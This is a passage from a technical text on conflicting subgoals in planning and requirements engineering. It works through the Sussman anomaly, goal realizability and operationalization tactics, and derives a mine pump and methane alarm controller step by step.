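*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues) discusses GOAL, an agent programming language that allows an agent to have contradictory goals, because the agent can achieve p, drop it as done, and achieve not-p later. So having the goals a and b isn't the same as having the goal a ∧ b.

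An agent that meets two maintenance goals separately also meets them together, since □a ∧ □b is equivalent to □(a ∧ b). The same is true of achievement goals if each condition lasts once the agent has achieved it, because both conditions then hold once the agent achieves the second. It can fail when achieving one condition undoes the other.

### Three blocks

The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C stands on A. A robot arm can pick up a block if nothing is on top of it and put it on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

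Each half of the goal is simple on its own:

- To get A onto B, the arm moves C to the table and then puts A on B.
- To get B onto C, the arm puts B on C.

The arm has to undo whichever subgoal it achieves first in order to achieve the other. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can pick up B. If it puts B on C first, C is still on A, so it has to take B off again before it can get to A.

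The solution is to move C to the table, B onto C and A onto B. These are the same moves as in the two separate plans, but the plan for B has to go in the middle of the plan for A. An arm that finishes the plan for A first then has to move A off B and back again, so it needs five moves instead of three.

### A test for interference that may never finish

A planner can find the right order by keeping track of what each step is for. Pollock uses causal links for this in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*. A causal link records that one step brings about a condition (or that the condition holds at the start) and that a later step needs it. Another step undermines the link if it can come in between and make the condition false.

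When the planner merges the two plans for the tower, it initially requires only that C leave A before A moves. Putting A on B would violate the condition "nothing is on B", which the arm needs to move B, so B must move before A. Putting B on C would violate "nothing is on C", which the arm needs to move C, so C must move before B. The only order left is to move C, then B, then A, and this order works.

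Reordering doesn't always help. If an action does harm only in certain circumstances, the planner can instead add steps that prevent those circumstances, a repair called confrontation. For instance, if a pump is dangerous only in methane, the planner could add a step to ventilate the mine before the pump starts.

Both repairs depend on finding the interference. A cautious planner would propose a merged plan only after establishing that there is none. Most planning programs can do this because they are given a complete table of what each action does under which conditions. Pollock is interested in an autonomous agent in a complicated world, which has no such table and must work out the effects of its actions by reasoning.

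He makes the generous assumption that the agent needs only ordinary first-order logic. A program can list all the consequences of a first-order theory, so if two plans interfere, it will eventually find a proof that they do. If they don't interfere, the program can't in general stop and conclude this, because a proof of interference might still turn up later. A planner that waits to confirm that its plans don't interfere may therefore never finish.

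Changing the planning method doesn't help either. Pollock proves that no program can list all and only the correct solutions to an agent's planning problems if the agent can list the true statements about its actions' effects but has no procedure for deciding whether a given statement is on the list.

Pollock's answer is for the agent to reason defeasibly, which means drawing a conclusion while being ready to withdraw it. The agent presumes that the merged plan works, keeps looking for interference, and acts if it has found none by the time it has to start. Pollock argues that an agent which demanded certainty could never finish a plan and carry it out.

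The pump controller avoids the problem, at least on paper, because it has two inputs and two outputs, and a program can decide whether a set of goals about four such signals is consistent. But running the pump might, for example, draw methane out of the rock, and checking won't reveal this if the model of the mine doesn't include it. The designer can prove that there is no interference within the model, but has to presume, as Pollock's agent does, that there is none outside it.

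### What separate planning saves

Designers accept these risks because searching for a whole plan at once takes a lot of computation. An agent with 3 choices at each of 12 steps has 3¹² = 531,441 sequences to consider. If the task splits into four subgoals of 3 steps each, and the agent can plan for each independently, it has only 4 × 3³ = 108, because the 27 sequences for each subgoal are added rather than multiplied.

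How much of this saving the agent can keep depends on how the subgoals affect each other. Richard Korf, who studied planning as a search problem in the 1980s, distinguished three classes:

- *Independent* subgoals: an action that serves one subgoal has no effect on the others. The agent can take them in any order, and the shortest plans for the parts make up a shortest plan for the whole.
- *Serializable* subgoals: there is an order in which the agent can achieve them one at a time without undoing any. Socks and shoes are an example. The agent can still divide the search, but it has to find the order, and the combined plan may be longer than necessary.
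- *Non-serializable* subgoals: there is no such order. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube piece by piece has to disturb pieces that are already in place to get the next one in. People manage by memorising sequences of turns that disturb the earlier pieces and put them back by the end.

The blocks problem is non-serializable, though only just. If the arm happens to move C to the table before it puts B on C, it can then add A without undoing anything. But a planner working on "B on C" alone has no reason to move C, since it can put B on C where C stands.

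Programs can also look for an order for the subgoals themselves. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner define a number called width and give a search procedure whose running time grows exponentially with it. In many standard test domains, the width is small when the goal is a single condition, so those problems are easy. For goals with several conditions, they use the same procedure both to split the goal into a series of subgoals and to solve each one. This suggests that much of the difficulty in these domains comes from having to achieve the conditions together, rather than from the individual conditions.

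### Choices that fail one level down

Subgoals that look compatible at one level of detail can conflict at the next. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang named the condition that rules this out the downward refinement property. A hierarchy has this property if every plan that works at an abstract level can be refined into a plan that works at the level below. A planner can then choose an abstract plan without ever having to revise it.

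Without the property, the planner may try every way of filling in an abstract plan, find that none works, and have to start again with another. In the example above, if the planner has to try ten abstract plans before it finds one it can fill in, it examines up to 1,080 sequences instead of 108, which is still far fewer than in the undivided search. But if it has to try ten at each of four levels, and discovers every failure only at the lowest level, the figure rises to 1,080,000, about twice the size of the undivided search.

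The mine is a case where the property fails. "The mine never floods" seemed a good way to protect the miners, and *Start*, *Keep running* and *Rate* were enough to secure it. The conflict appears only at the level of pump commands, where no controller can always prevent flooding and also respect the methane goal. The designer then has to return to the first choice, between keeping the mine dry and evacuating it in time. Comparing "the pump starts within 2 minutes" with the methane goal before working out the deadlines would have revealed the conflict sooner.

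### Best for each part and best for the whole

Even when subgoals don't conflict, pursuing each in the best way can be wasteful. Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a room and then reach a lift. The room has two doors:

| Door | Robot to door | Door to lift | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 3 metres | 8 metres | 11 metres |
| South | 5 metres | 2 metres | 7 metres |

If the subtask is to leave the room by the shortest route, the robot takes the north door and travels 11 metres in total. Leaving by the south door would take it further to get out of the room but make the whole trip shorter.

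Thomas Dietterich introduced terms for this in his work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A behaviour is recursively optimal if the agent does each subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own measure, given how it does the smaller subtasks within it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other behaviour that fits the hierarchy does better on the whole task. Here the 11-metre route is recursively optimal, and the 7-metre route is hierarchically optimal. Neither is necessarily the best possible route. If the room had a hatch straight into the lift, a robot whose hierarchy included only doors would never use it.

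Recursive optimality is useful because the robot can reuse the same way out of the room whatever it has to do next. The designer can correct the subtask by adding a penalty of 6 metres for leaving by the north door, which is the extra distance from there to the lift. The north door then counts as 9 metres and the south door as 5, so the robot correctly chooses the south door. But with that penalty, the subtask suits only robots that are going to the lift.

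### Conflicts that arise only in some circumstances

The mine's goals don't contradict each other outright. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, use a simplified version of the same example. With ○ for "at the next moment", their two goals are:

- □(methane → ○ pump off)
- □(high water → ○ pump on)

A controller can satisfy both goals as long as methane and high water never occur together. A consistency test only checks whether both goals hold on at least one run, so these goals pass it.

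Requirements engineers call goals like these divergent. Goals diverge if there is a boundary condition, meaning a circumstance that satisfies three requirements:

1. Given the domain properties, the goals can't all hold if the circumstance occurs.
2. If the designer drops any one of the goals, the rest can hold.
3. The circumstance isn't just the negation of the goals taken together.

The last requirement rules out the condition "at least one of the goals fails", which is incompatible with any set of goals and gives the designer no information. For the pump, the boundary condition is ◊(high water ∧ methane).

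Degiovanni and colleagues use a program to find such conditions. It splits the goals into what must be true now and what must be true from the next moment on, and uses this to build a graph of all the ways the goals could hold. It then deletes the contradictory parts, and any situation the remaining graph doesn't cover is a candidate boundary condition. For the pump, the resulting formula covers high water and methane together, but also high water with the pump off, where the controller may simply have broken one goal. The program therefore has to test its candidates against the second requirement.

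A designer who has already written down when the controller must and may perform each operation can use a quicker check. Van Lamsweerde's rule is that whenever one goal triggers an operation that is possible at that moment, every precondition that other goals put on the operation must hold too. The flood goal triggers "switch the pump on" when the water is at the mark and the pump is off. The methane goal adds the precondition that the methane isn't critical. The methane would therefore have to be below critical whenever the water is at the mark and the pump is off, but nothing the designer believes about the mine guarantees this.

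If high water and critical methane could never occur together, the designer could add this to the beliefs and the conflict would disappear, but a geologist would need to be very confident to approve that assumption.

Conflicts over resources need a different check, because comparing goals two at a time can miss them. In an example from Winikoff and colleagues, an agent has 50 units of energy. One goal needs 20 units, and another has two subgoals that need 25 each. The first goal and either subgoal together need 45 units, but the first goal and both subgoals need 70. If the resource were reusable and the agent pursued the two subgoals one after the other, 45 units would be enough.

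Sometimes subgoals conflict only because of the plans chosen to achieve them. Winikoff and colleagues imagine a cat that wants to eat and to scratch the table, with food both on the table and on a shelf. The cat can do both at once if it eats the food on the table rather than the food on the shelf. In such cases, a designer can keep both goals by choosing another branch of an OR-refinement.

### Ranking, weakening, rebuilding and buying

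When no choice of plans removes the conflict, the simplest remedy is to rank the goals. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers often do this, and some agent programming languages let the designer write the ranking as a prioritized conjunction. Ranking requires no new equipment and always determines what the controller does, but it doesn't help achieve the lower-ranked goal. If the methane goal ranks first, the pump stays off and the mine may flood within 3 minutes with everybody still inside.

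A designer can instead weaken one of the goals so that it no longer applies in the conflicting case. There are two ways to do this for the pump:

- □(high water ∧ ¬methane → ○ pump on)
- □(methane ∧ ¬high water → ○ pump off)

Weakening the flood goal produces the same behaviour as ranking the methane goal first, but it also states the exception in the goal itself, so the designer can repeat the completeness test and see whether the parent goal still follows. Here it doesn't, because the pump alone no longer keeps the mine dry, so something else has to protect the miners when there is methane.

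Changing the environment can preserve both goals or at least gain time. For example, the company could dig a larger pit or ventilate the mine better. These changes take money and labour, and the designer must rely on new beliefs that can become false, since pits silt up and fans break down.

Adding a capability can remove the conflict. The pump mustn't run in methane because it might make a spark, so the designer could replace the ban on pumping with a ban on sparks and buy a pump driven by compressed air. Van Lamsweerde lists this kind of goal substitution among the ways to resolve conflicts. It is probably the best remedy if the company can afford the new pump, though the designer then has to rely on that pump never making a spark.

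To apply these remedies, somebody must be entitled to choose among them. For conflicts between different people's goals, van Lamsweerde describes negotiation in rounds. In each round, the engineers identify everyone involved and what they want, record the conflicts and their risks, and look for a set of goals that everyone can accept.

### The pump's second step

Suppose the company won't buy a new pump. The designer ranks the methane goal above keeping the mine dry, because a flood may give people time to leave and an explosion doesn't. The goal "the mine never floods" then has an exception. In that case, the top-level goal depends on the alternative the designer put aside earlier, which is that the mine is empty before it floods.

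Somebody has now timed the miners, and the last one gets out 20 minutes after the alarm starts. The controller has 1 minute to sound the alarm, the same as it has to switch on the pump. So the miners need 21 minutes' warning, but the mark's current position gives them 3.

Ranking or weakening the subgoals can't add the missing 18 minutes, so the designer changes the environment by lowering the water sensor until there are 240 cubic metres of space above it. At the maximum inflow, the mine then floods 24 minutes after the water reaches the sensor.

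Not all of that time is available for the evacuation, because the methane may turn critical after the water reaches the mark. In the worst case, the controller takes its full minute to give the command, the pump takes its full minute to respond, and the methane turns critical just as the pump would have started. By then 20 cubic metres of water have entered. The remaining 220 take 22 minutes to enter, one minute more than the miners need.

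If the methane turns critical after the pump has started, there is at least as much time, because the water above the mark never exceeds 20 cubic metres before the pump starts and only falls while the pump is running.

The subgoals for the controller are now:

- *Command*: whenever the water is at or above the mark and the methane isn't critical, the command is on within 1 minute, unless the methane turns critical first.
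- *Hold*: once the command is on, it stays on until the water is below the mark or the methane turns critical.
- *Alarm*: whenever the water is at or above the mark while the methane is critical, the alarm is on within 1 minute.
- *Keep sounding*: once the alarm is on, it stays on until the water is below the mark.

The methane goal remains as it was.

*Keep sounding* is easy to leave out. Suppose the methane clears after 10 minutes, when there may be 120 cubic metres of water above the mark. If the alarm stopped then, the miners would go back in. If the methane returned, the mine could flood in 12 minutes, but they would need 21 minutes to get out.

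If the methane stays critical for hours, the mine floods with nobody in it. The top-level goal still holds, but the company loses its equipment. If it wants to protect the equipment, it needs to add that as another goal. The water will also be above the lower mark more often, so the miners will sometimes have to leave even though the methane would have cleared long before the water became dangerous.

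The arithmetic depends on the pit holding 240 cubic metres above the sensor, on the water being below the new mark when the controller goes into service, and on everyone, including the person furthest from the exit, getting out within 20 minutes. The methane goal also has a timing problem, because the pump takes up to 1 minute to respond. If the controller switches the pump off only once the methane is critical, the pump may keep running in critical methane for up to a minute.

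## Fitting subgoals to what the agent can sense and do

The pump must never run while the methane level is critical, but the designer can't assign this goal directly to the controller. The controller doesn't measure methane and can only send commands to the pump. To meet the goal, it would have to send the stop command up to a minute before the methane became critical. The designer therefore has to replace the goal with subgoals that can each be met by a single sensor, machine, person or program. The controller's subgoals then have to become rules about when its outputs may or must change.

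### When an agent can meet a goal by itself

Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, describe an agent by the variables it monitors and the variables it controls. They count sensors, motors and people as agents too, so the same test applies to everyone and everything that might receive a goal. An agent's behaviour fixes which values its controlled variables may have at the start. After each history of the monitored and controlled variables, it also fixes which values the controlled variables may take next. A goal G is realizable by an agent if some behaviour of this kind gives

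RUN(agent) = HIST(G)

where RUN(agent) is the set of all histories that the behaviour allows, and HIST(G) is the set of all histories that satisfy the goal.

Their example is also a mine pump, with three versions of one goal:

- Whenever the high-water signal is on, the pump switch is on at the next moment. The controller monitors the signal and controls the switch, so this goal is realizable.
- Whenever the water is high, the pump motor is on at the next moment. The controller neither monitors the water level nor controls the motor, so this goal isn't realizable.
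- Whenever the water is high, the pump switch is on at the next moment. The controller could guarantee this by leaving the switch on for ever, but that would exclude histories that the goal permits, such as those in which the switch is off while the water is low.

Because the definition requires the two sets to be equal, the version with the water level and the switch isn't realizable either. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper's earlier definition of realizability, for program specifications, required only that every run of the program satisfy the specification. By their test, a pump that never stops would be acceptable. The stricter test is useful when an agent has several goals, because an agent that can meet one goal only by doing more than that goal requires may have no freedom left to meet the others.

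It isn't practical to go through every possible behaviour, so Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable exactly when it refers to something the agent can't monitor, constrains something the agent can't control, depends on the future, becomes impossible in circumstances outside the agent's control, or sets no deadline. Each of these five causes has its own repairs, which they call tactics.

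### Variables out of reach

Suppose an aircraft's reverse thrust should be enabled whenever the plane is moving on the runway, but the autopilot can't monitor whether the plane is on the runway. The usual tactic is to replace the original variable in the goal with one the agent can monitor, and add an accuracy goal, which requires the two variables to agree.

In this example, Letier and van Lamsweerde apply the tactic twice. They replace "moving on the runway" with "the wheels are turning", and then replace that with "the wheel sensor is sending pulses". The autopilot's goal is now to enable reverse thrust whenever there are pulses, which it can do. The sensor has the accuracy goal of sending pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The remaining link is a belief about the environment, that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.

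They point out that this belief is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane on a wet runway. The refinement is still logically correct, but one of its premises is false. In their view, writers on formal specification often neglect accuracy goals, even though many serious accidents that people blame on poor requirements stem from problems with these goals.

For a variable the agent can't control, the designer can use the milestone pattern. Suppose a hospital wants a nurse to attend to any patient whose pulse leaves the safe range. Monitoring software can't make a nurse walk to a bed, but it can raise an alarm there. The designer then splits the goal into two subgoals. The software raises an alarm when the pulse is unsafe, and a nurse comes when there is an alarm. The nurse's part is an expectation, which the hospital has to support with staff and training.

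### Goals that depend on the future

At a level crossing, the gate should be open whenever no train will be in the crossing during the next d minutes. But the controller can act only on where trains have been. One tactic is anticipation, which uses something the agent can observe now to predict what comes later. For instance, a sensor up the line could signal to the controller when a train is d minutes away, provided that all trains travel at the same speed. If some are slower, the gate will close too early for them, and the designer has to weaken the goal to allow this.

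A goal can also require an agent to respond slightly faster than it can. One example is "Whenever the train is moving, its doors are closed." In Letier and van Lamsweerde's model, an agent reads its inputs at one moment and sets its outputs at the next, so a controller that reacts to movement is always one moment late. One of their tactics is to replace the current condition with the previous one, so that the doors must be closed if the train was moving a moment ago. This makes the goal realizable, but it allows the doors of a moving train to be open for a moment. Another tactic is mutual exclusion. For example, the railway could let the train start only after the doors have closed and keep them locked until it stops.

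The mine's methane goal has the same fault, because of the pump's delay in stopping.

### Impossible circumstances and missing deadlines

An ambulance service wants to mobilize an ambulance from the same sector within 3 minutes of every reported incident. No dispatcher can do this if the sector has no available ambulance during those 3 minutes. Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest that the designer either weaken the goal by adding "unless no ambulance is available" or prevent the shortage by adding a companion goal that every sector always has an available ambulance. They recommend prevention for safety goals if the exception is intolerable, though someone then has to provide enough ambulances.

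The mine's conflict is of the same kind if we treat the flood and methane goals as a single goal. The designer has already repaired it by weakening the flood goal.

A goal without a deadline, such as "whenever the pulse is unsafe, an alarm sounds sooner or later", is unrealizable for a different reason. As in the lift example, the alarm may still sound later, so no finite part of a run can violate the goal. No rule about single steps can therefore exclude exactly the runs in which the alarm never sounds. Setting a deadline or replacing "sooner or later" with "at the next moment" fixes this.

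### One goal with several faults

A goal can be unrealizable for several reasons at once. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the example of the London Ambulance Service, whose goal is to respond to every urgent call by mobilizing, within 3 minutes, an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes. The dispatch software can't observe the incident or the ambulances, can't make an ambulance set off, and can't meet the goal if no available ambulance is near enough.

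They repair the goal in four steps:

1. A control assistant fills in an incident form with the accurate location. The software can read the form, though it can't see the incident.
2. The software issues an allocation order, and the ambulance staff act on it. The order is the milestone between the form and the departure.
3. The service keeps an available ambulance within 11 minutes of every location, and the software's own goal makes an exception for when there is none.
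4. The software keeps a record of each ambulance's position and availability, and somebody or something has to keep the record accurate.

The software then has to issue an order for an ambulance that is near and available according to its records, if there is one, which it can do by itself. The 3 minutes now have to cover filling in the form, choosing an ambulance and getting it moving, so each party gets only part of that time.

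In their case studies, Letier and van Lamsweerde often applied the tactics in different orders and reached the same requirements each time, though the intermediate goals differed. The theorem covers every cause of failure, but their list of repairs for each cause is open-ended and doesn't help the designer choose the best one.

### Knowing enough to carry out the plan

Even an agent that can perform every step of a plan may not know enough to do so. Lapouchnian and Lespérance, in *Modeling Mental States in Agent-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, distinguish whether a plan is physically executable from whether it is epistemically feasible, meaning that the agent knows enough to carry it out. They define an agent as knowing something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible, which is much like Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition of information.

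The example is a program that schedules meetings. It asks the person calling the meeting for a range of dates, removes the weekends, asks each participant for their free days, looks for days that suit everyone, and tries these one by one. Two of the steps have guards, which are conditions that block a step until they are true. The program can't remove the weekends until it has the dates, and it can't compare schedules until it has everyone's.

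A guard stops the program from acting before it has the information it needs, but doesn't supply that information. If one participant never answers, the program waits forever. Lapouchnian and Lespérance avoid part of this problem by assuming that communication is reliable and that agents send only true information. A designer who can't assume this needs a deadline for replies and a rule for what to do if they don't arrive.

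Writing out the plan can also show that the goal was too ambitious. "The meeting is scheduled" isn't always achievable, so the goal is weakened to let the program also succeed by establishing that no date suits everyone, that somebody has declined every suitable date, or that no room is free.

### What the agent may do and what it must do

Once a goal is realizable, the designer can turn it into rules about outputs. This step is called operationalization, and Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, base it on operations such as "switch the pump on". Each operation takes one step of time, and the designer describes it with several kinds of condition:

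- The *domain precondition* and *domain postcondition* define the operation. For "switch the pump on", the command is off before and on afterwards.
- A *required precondition* is a permission. The agent may perform the operation only when this condition is true.
- A *required trigger* is an obligation. The agent must perform the operation when this condition is true, provided that the domain precondition is true as well.
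- A *required postcondition* is anything else that has to be true after the operation.

Take the goal that whenever the high-water signal is on, the pump command is on at the next moment. Let H stand for "the signal is on" and P for "the command is on". With ○ for "at the next moment", the goal is H ⇒ ○P. Two conditions are enough to guarantee it:

- "Switch the pump on" has the trigger H. In logic, this is H ∧ ¬P ⇒ ○P.
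- "Switch the pump off" has the required precondition ¬H. In logic, this is P ∧ ○¬P ⇒ ¬H.

The proof considers any moment at which H is true.

1. If the command is off, the trigger applies, so the command is on at the next moment.
2. If the command is on, suppose that it is off at the next moment. The controller must then have switched it off, which it may do only if H is false. But H is true, so the command stays on.
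3. In both cases, ○P is true.

Letier and van Lamsweerde expect a first draft to contain only the trigger, which would let the controller switch the pump off in high water. Some specification languages hide this mistake because they assume nothing changes unless a rule requires it. The goal then seems safe until someone adds an operation that switches the pump off for another reason.

To avoid this, Letier and van Lamsweerde assume the opposite, that anything may change unless a rule forbids it. They also count every change of the command from on to off as an instance of "switch the pump off", whatever name the designer gives it. An operation added later that turns the command off must therefore respect the same precondition.

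The tests for a correct operationalization resemble those for a refinement, with two differences. The conditions must not be stronger than the goal, and the proof must not use beliefs about the environment, because the agent must be able to meet the goal by itself. The pump's two conditions pass because they are equivalent to the goal and the proof involves only the signal and the command.

Goals with deadlines need a trigger that depends on past states. Suppose the alarm must be on within d ticks of a critical methane reading. The agent must switch it on if there was such a reading d − 1 ticks ago and the alarm has been off ever since. Switching takes one tick, so this is the last moment at which the agent can still meet the deadline, though it may act sooner.

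Letier and van Lamsweerde prove such patterns once, and designers can then fill in their own conditions. This is useful only if most goals have one of a few standard forms, and there is some evidence that they do. Dwyer and colleagues, whose patterns Letier and van Lamsweerde partly adapted, collected 555 specifications from the literature and found that 92 per cent matched one of their patterns.

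### Tables

A list of operations can be hard to read because the conditions on one output may be spread over several entries. *Deriving Tabular Event-Based Specifications from Goal-Oriented Requirements Models* (De Landtsheer, Letier and van Lamsweerde) translates such lists into SCR, a control-software notation with a table for each output.

An SCR machine is deterministic, so the designer has to decide what the agent does when it may perform an operation but doesn't have to. For each operation, they choose either an eager agent, which acts as soon as it has permission, or a lazy one, which acts only when obliged to. Neither choice breaks a rule as long as every trigger implies the operation's required preconditions. SCR also forbids any change that the tables don't specify, so the designer has to confirm that the list of operations is complete.

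De Landtsheer and colleagues use the nuclear plant's safety-injection software, which was described earlier. An event table lists the changes that give an output a new value. For instance, the injection signal goes off when the water pressure stops being too low or when the operator overrides the system. If the output depends only on current conditions, the designer can simplify the event table into a condition table:

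| Water pressure | Injection signal on | Injection signal off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | If the system isn't overridden | If the system is overridden |
| Permitted or too high | Never | Always |

The derived tables were nearly identical to an SCR specification that other engineers had published. One difference was an extra event in the published version. De Landtsheer and colleagues found this event hard to explain without a record of the goal behind it, whereas they could trace every expression in their own tables to a goal.

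The translation changes the timing of responses. In the operations, an agent responds one step after it reads an input. SCR assumes that the machine reacts infinitely fast, so the response belongs to the same step as the change in the input. When De Landtsheer and colleagues compared the two specifications with a model checker, a program that searches all possible runs of a model, the injection signals sometimes differed, but they were almost always equal if the inputs changed only rarely.

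### Ticks and events

The mismatch is greater for transition systems, which describe software as states and the events that lead from one to another. *Deriving event-based transition systems from goal-oriented requirements models* (Letier, Kramer and colleagues, 2008) translates operations into this form so that the LTSA tool can analyse and animate them.

The operations are synchronous, so all variables advance together, one unit of time per step, and several can change at once. The transition system is asynchronous, so events happen one after another with no fixed time between them. "At the next moment" would there mean "after the next event", which might be somebody pressing an unrelated button.

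The solution is to make the tick of the clock an event. The goal "if there is methane, the pump is off at the next moment" becomes

□(tick → (methane → ○(¬tick W (tick ∧ ¬pump on))))

where W means "unless", as before. If there is methane at one tick, there must be no further tick until one at which the pump is off. Other events can happen in between.

This can stop time in the model. Suppose the goal requires the pump to be off at the next tick, but the controller switches it on, and the model allows the pump to change only once between ticks. The next tick would violate the goal, so the model can't perform it. No run violates the goal, but only because time stops first. The designer therefore has to check separately that the clock always ticks again (□◊tick).

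Letier and colleagues conclude that synchronous temporal logic makes it harder to move smoothly from requirements to models of software architecture.

### Finding the conditions automatically

*Automated Goal Operationalisation Based on Interpolation and SAT Solving* (Degiovanni, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that finds permissions and triggers. It starts with operations that are always permitted and never required. A model checker then looks for a run that violates a goal, and the program changes a condition to exclude that run. It repeats this until the model checker finds no more violations or the program can't find a repair.

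To find out what is wrong with a run, the program computes an interpolant. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only terms that occur in both. For example, if A is p ∧ q and B is ¬q ∧ r, then q is an interpolant. Here A describes the run and B is the goal, so the interpolant describes how the run violates the goal.

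In one run, methane appears and then the controller switches the pump on. The interpolant is "there is methane and the pump is on". The program regresses this condition through "switch the pump on", as described earlier for the rising water, and gets "there is methane". It therefore forbids switching the pump on when there is methane.

In another run, the water is high, there is no methane, and nobody switches the pump on. There is no harmful operation to forbid, so the program looks for a permitted operation that would have prevented the violation. It finds "switch the pump on" and adds high water without methane as a trigger for it.

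The program found eight conditions for the safety-injection system and eight for the mine pump. Four of the pump's conditions are permissions that keep time from stopping, and the other four are triggers that secure the remaining goals. Each round took less than a second. Degiovanni and colleagues compared this with the method in *Learning Operational Requirements from Goal Models* (Alrajeh and colleagues, 2009), in which an engineer supplies examples of good behaviour and a learning program generalizes from them. That method took about 29 seconds per round for the pump and between 6 and 18 for the safety-injection system.

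The learning program also generalized too far. It produced a rule requiring the controller to switch the pump on whenever the water was high, although an earlier rule forbade this when methane was present. When both conditions held, time could not advance in the model, and the engineer had to supply more examples or correct the learned rule by hand.

Degiovanni and colleagues show that their program always terminates for safety goals, which require that something bad never happens. But it may stop without finding a solution even when one exists, because a change that helps one goal can remove behaviour that another goal needs. They tested it on only two small systems and left open how well it scales.

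They also disagree with Letier and van Lamsweerde about deadlines. They argue that a deadline may be unknown, or so long that the model checker has to count too many ticks. Their program can handle some goals that have no deadline, such as "if the mine is free of methane infinitely often, then the water is below the high mark infinitely often". The evidence for this part is weaker because they had to write the test goals themselves and remove some safety goals that would have made the test goals redundant.

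### The pump's final specification

Suppose methane is critical at 1.5 per cent and rises by at most 0.2 percentage points a minute. The pump can take 1 minute to stop, so the controller must send the stop command by the time methane reaches 1.3 per cent. A sensor set to 1.3 would leave the controller no time to react. The designer therefore sets it to 1.2, which methane reaches at least 90 seconds before it becomes critical. The pump may take 60 of those seconds to stop, which leaves the controller at least 30 to react.

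A controller that reads its inputs every 10 seconds and sets its outputs at once sends the command within 10 seconds of the methane reaching 1.2 per cent. If it sets its outputs one step later, as in Letier and van Lamsweerde's model, it sends the command within 20 seconds. Either way, it meets the 30-second limit.

The methane signal now means "at least 1.2 per cent" rather than "critical", and the same change applies to *Command*, *Hold*, *Alarm* and *Keep sounding*. Between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, the pump stays off although it could run safely. The alarm has to protect the miners then, so they will have to leave the mine somewhat more often.

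The miners still have enough time to get out. In the worst case, the controller takes 20 seconds to switch the pump on, and the methane signal comes on a minute later, just as the pump would have started. The controller then takes 20 seconds to sound the alarm, and the miners take 20 minutes to leave. This adds up to 21 minutes and 40 seconds, and the mine takes at least 24 minutes to flood.

Nothing so far prevents the controller from running the pump in a dry pit or sounding the alarm all day. The designer therefore adds two goals. The pump command is on only when the water is high, and the alarm starts only when the water is high and the methane signal is on. With "low" for water below the mark, the operations now have these conditions:

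| Operation | The controller may do it only when | The controller must do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch the pump on | The water is high and the methane signal is off | Within 1 minute, if both remain true |
| Switch the pump off | The water is low or the methane signal is on | At the next reading if the water is low, and within 30 seconds if the methane signal comes on |
| Switch the alarm on | The water is high and the methane signal is on | Within 1 minute |
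| Switch the alarm off | The water is low | Never |

The designer chooses an eager controller, which performs each operation as soon as it may. This gives two rules:

- pump(t) = high(t) ∧ ¬methane(t)
- alarm(t) = high(t) ∧ (methane(t) ∨ alarm(t−1))

In words, the pump command is on when the water is high and the methane signal is off. The alarm is on when the water is high and either the methane signal is on or the alarm was already on. Before the first reading, the alarm is off. There are eight cases:

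| Water | Methane signal | Alarm before | Pump command | Alarm now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Low | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Low | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Low | On | On | Off | Off |
| High | Off | Off | On | Off |
| High | Off | On | On | On |
| High | On | Off | Off | On |
| High | On | On | Off | On |

The pump rule needs only the current inputs, but the alarm rule needs one bit of memory. Suppose that the water stays high while the methane signal comes on, goes off and comes on again:

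| Reading | Water | Methane signal | Alarm required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | Off | Off |
| 2 | High | On | On |
| 3 | High | Off | On |
| 4 | High | On | On |

The inputs are the same at readings 1 and 3, but the alarm has to be off at reading 1, when the pump can deal with the water, and on at reading 3, when *Keep sounding* applies because it isn't yet safe for the miners to go back in. A controller without memory could keep the miners safe only by sounding the alarm whenever the water was high, which would evacuate the mine every time the pump had ordinary work to do.

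The alarm rule can also be written without referring to earlier outputs. The alarm is on at reading t if and only if the methane signal was on at some reading k, no later than t, and the water has been high at every reading from k to t. Together with the pump rule, this gives the function f from input histories to outputs. The controller only has to store the alarm's previous state, not the whole history.

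A practical drawback is that the pump command may change every 10 seconds when the water hovers around the mark. With a second sensor for low water, like the one in Letier and van Lamsweerde's mine example, the controller could keep pumping until the water was well below the mark, but it would need another input and a second bit of memory.

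## Compiling goal-reduction rules into a program

The designer worked out the pump controller's two rules by hand, listing when the controller may and must perform each operation. Gapps, a programming language for robots from the late 1980s, automates the last part of this work. The programmer supplies a top-level goal and a set of goal-reduction rules. The compiler turns them into pairs of conditions and actions, and then into a digital circuit that computes the agent's outputs.

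Kaelbling's *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (1988) presented Gapps as an alternative to having robots plan while they act. A planner may still be searching when the robot has to respond. Planning also requires predicting what each action will do, which is hard when the actions are as small as "set the left wheel velocity to 200". A Gapps circuit delivers an output on every tick, after a fixed delay, because the compiler does all the reasoning about goals beforehand.

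### Rules and actions

A Gapps programmer uses the three kinds of goal described earlier, do(a), ach(p) and maint(p), and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A goal-reduction rule has the form

(defgoalr G G′)

and means that any action that leads to the goal G′ also leads to G. This is the subgoaling axiom, restated for actions. One of Kaelbling's rules is for reaching a place. If the robot isn't facing the place, the goal reduces to facing it, and otherwise to moving towards it.

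An action is a list of values, one for each output the agent controls. For a robot, the list might contain the speed of the left wheel, the speed of the right wheel and a string of words to speak. A rule about speech shouldn't have to mention the wheels, so the programmer can leave the wheel speeds blank, meaning that any value will do. Blanks let the compiler combine a program for talking with a program for driving.

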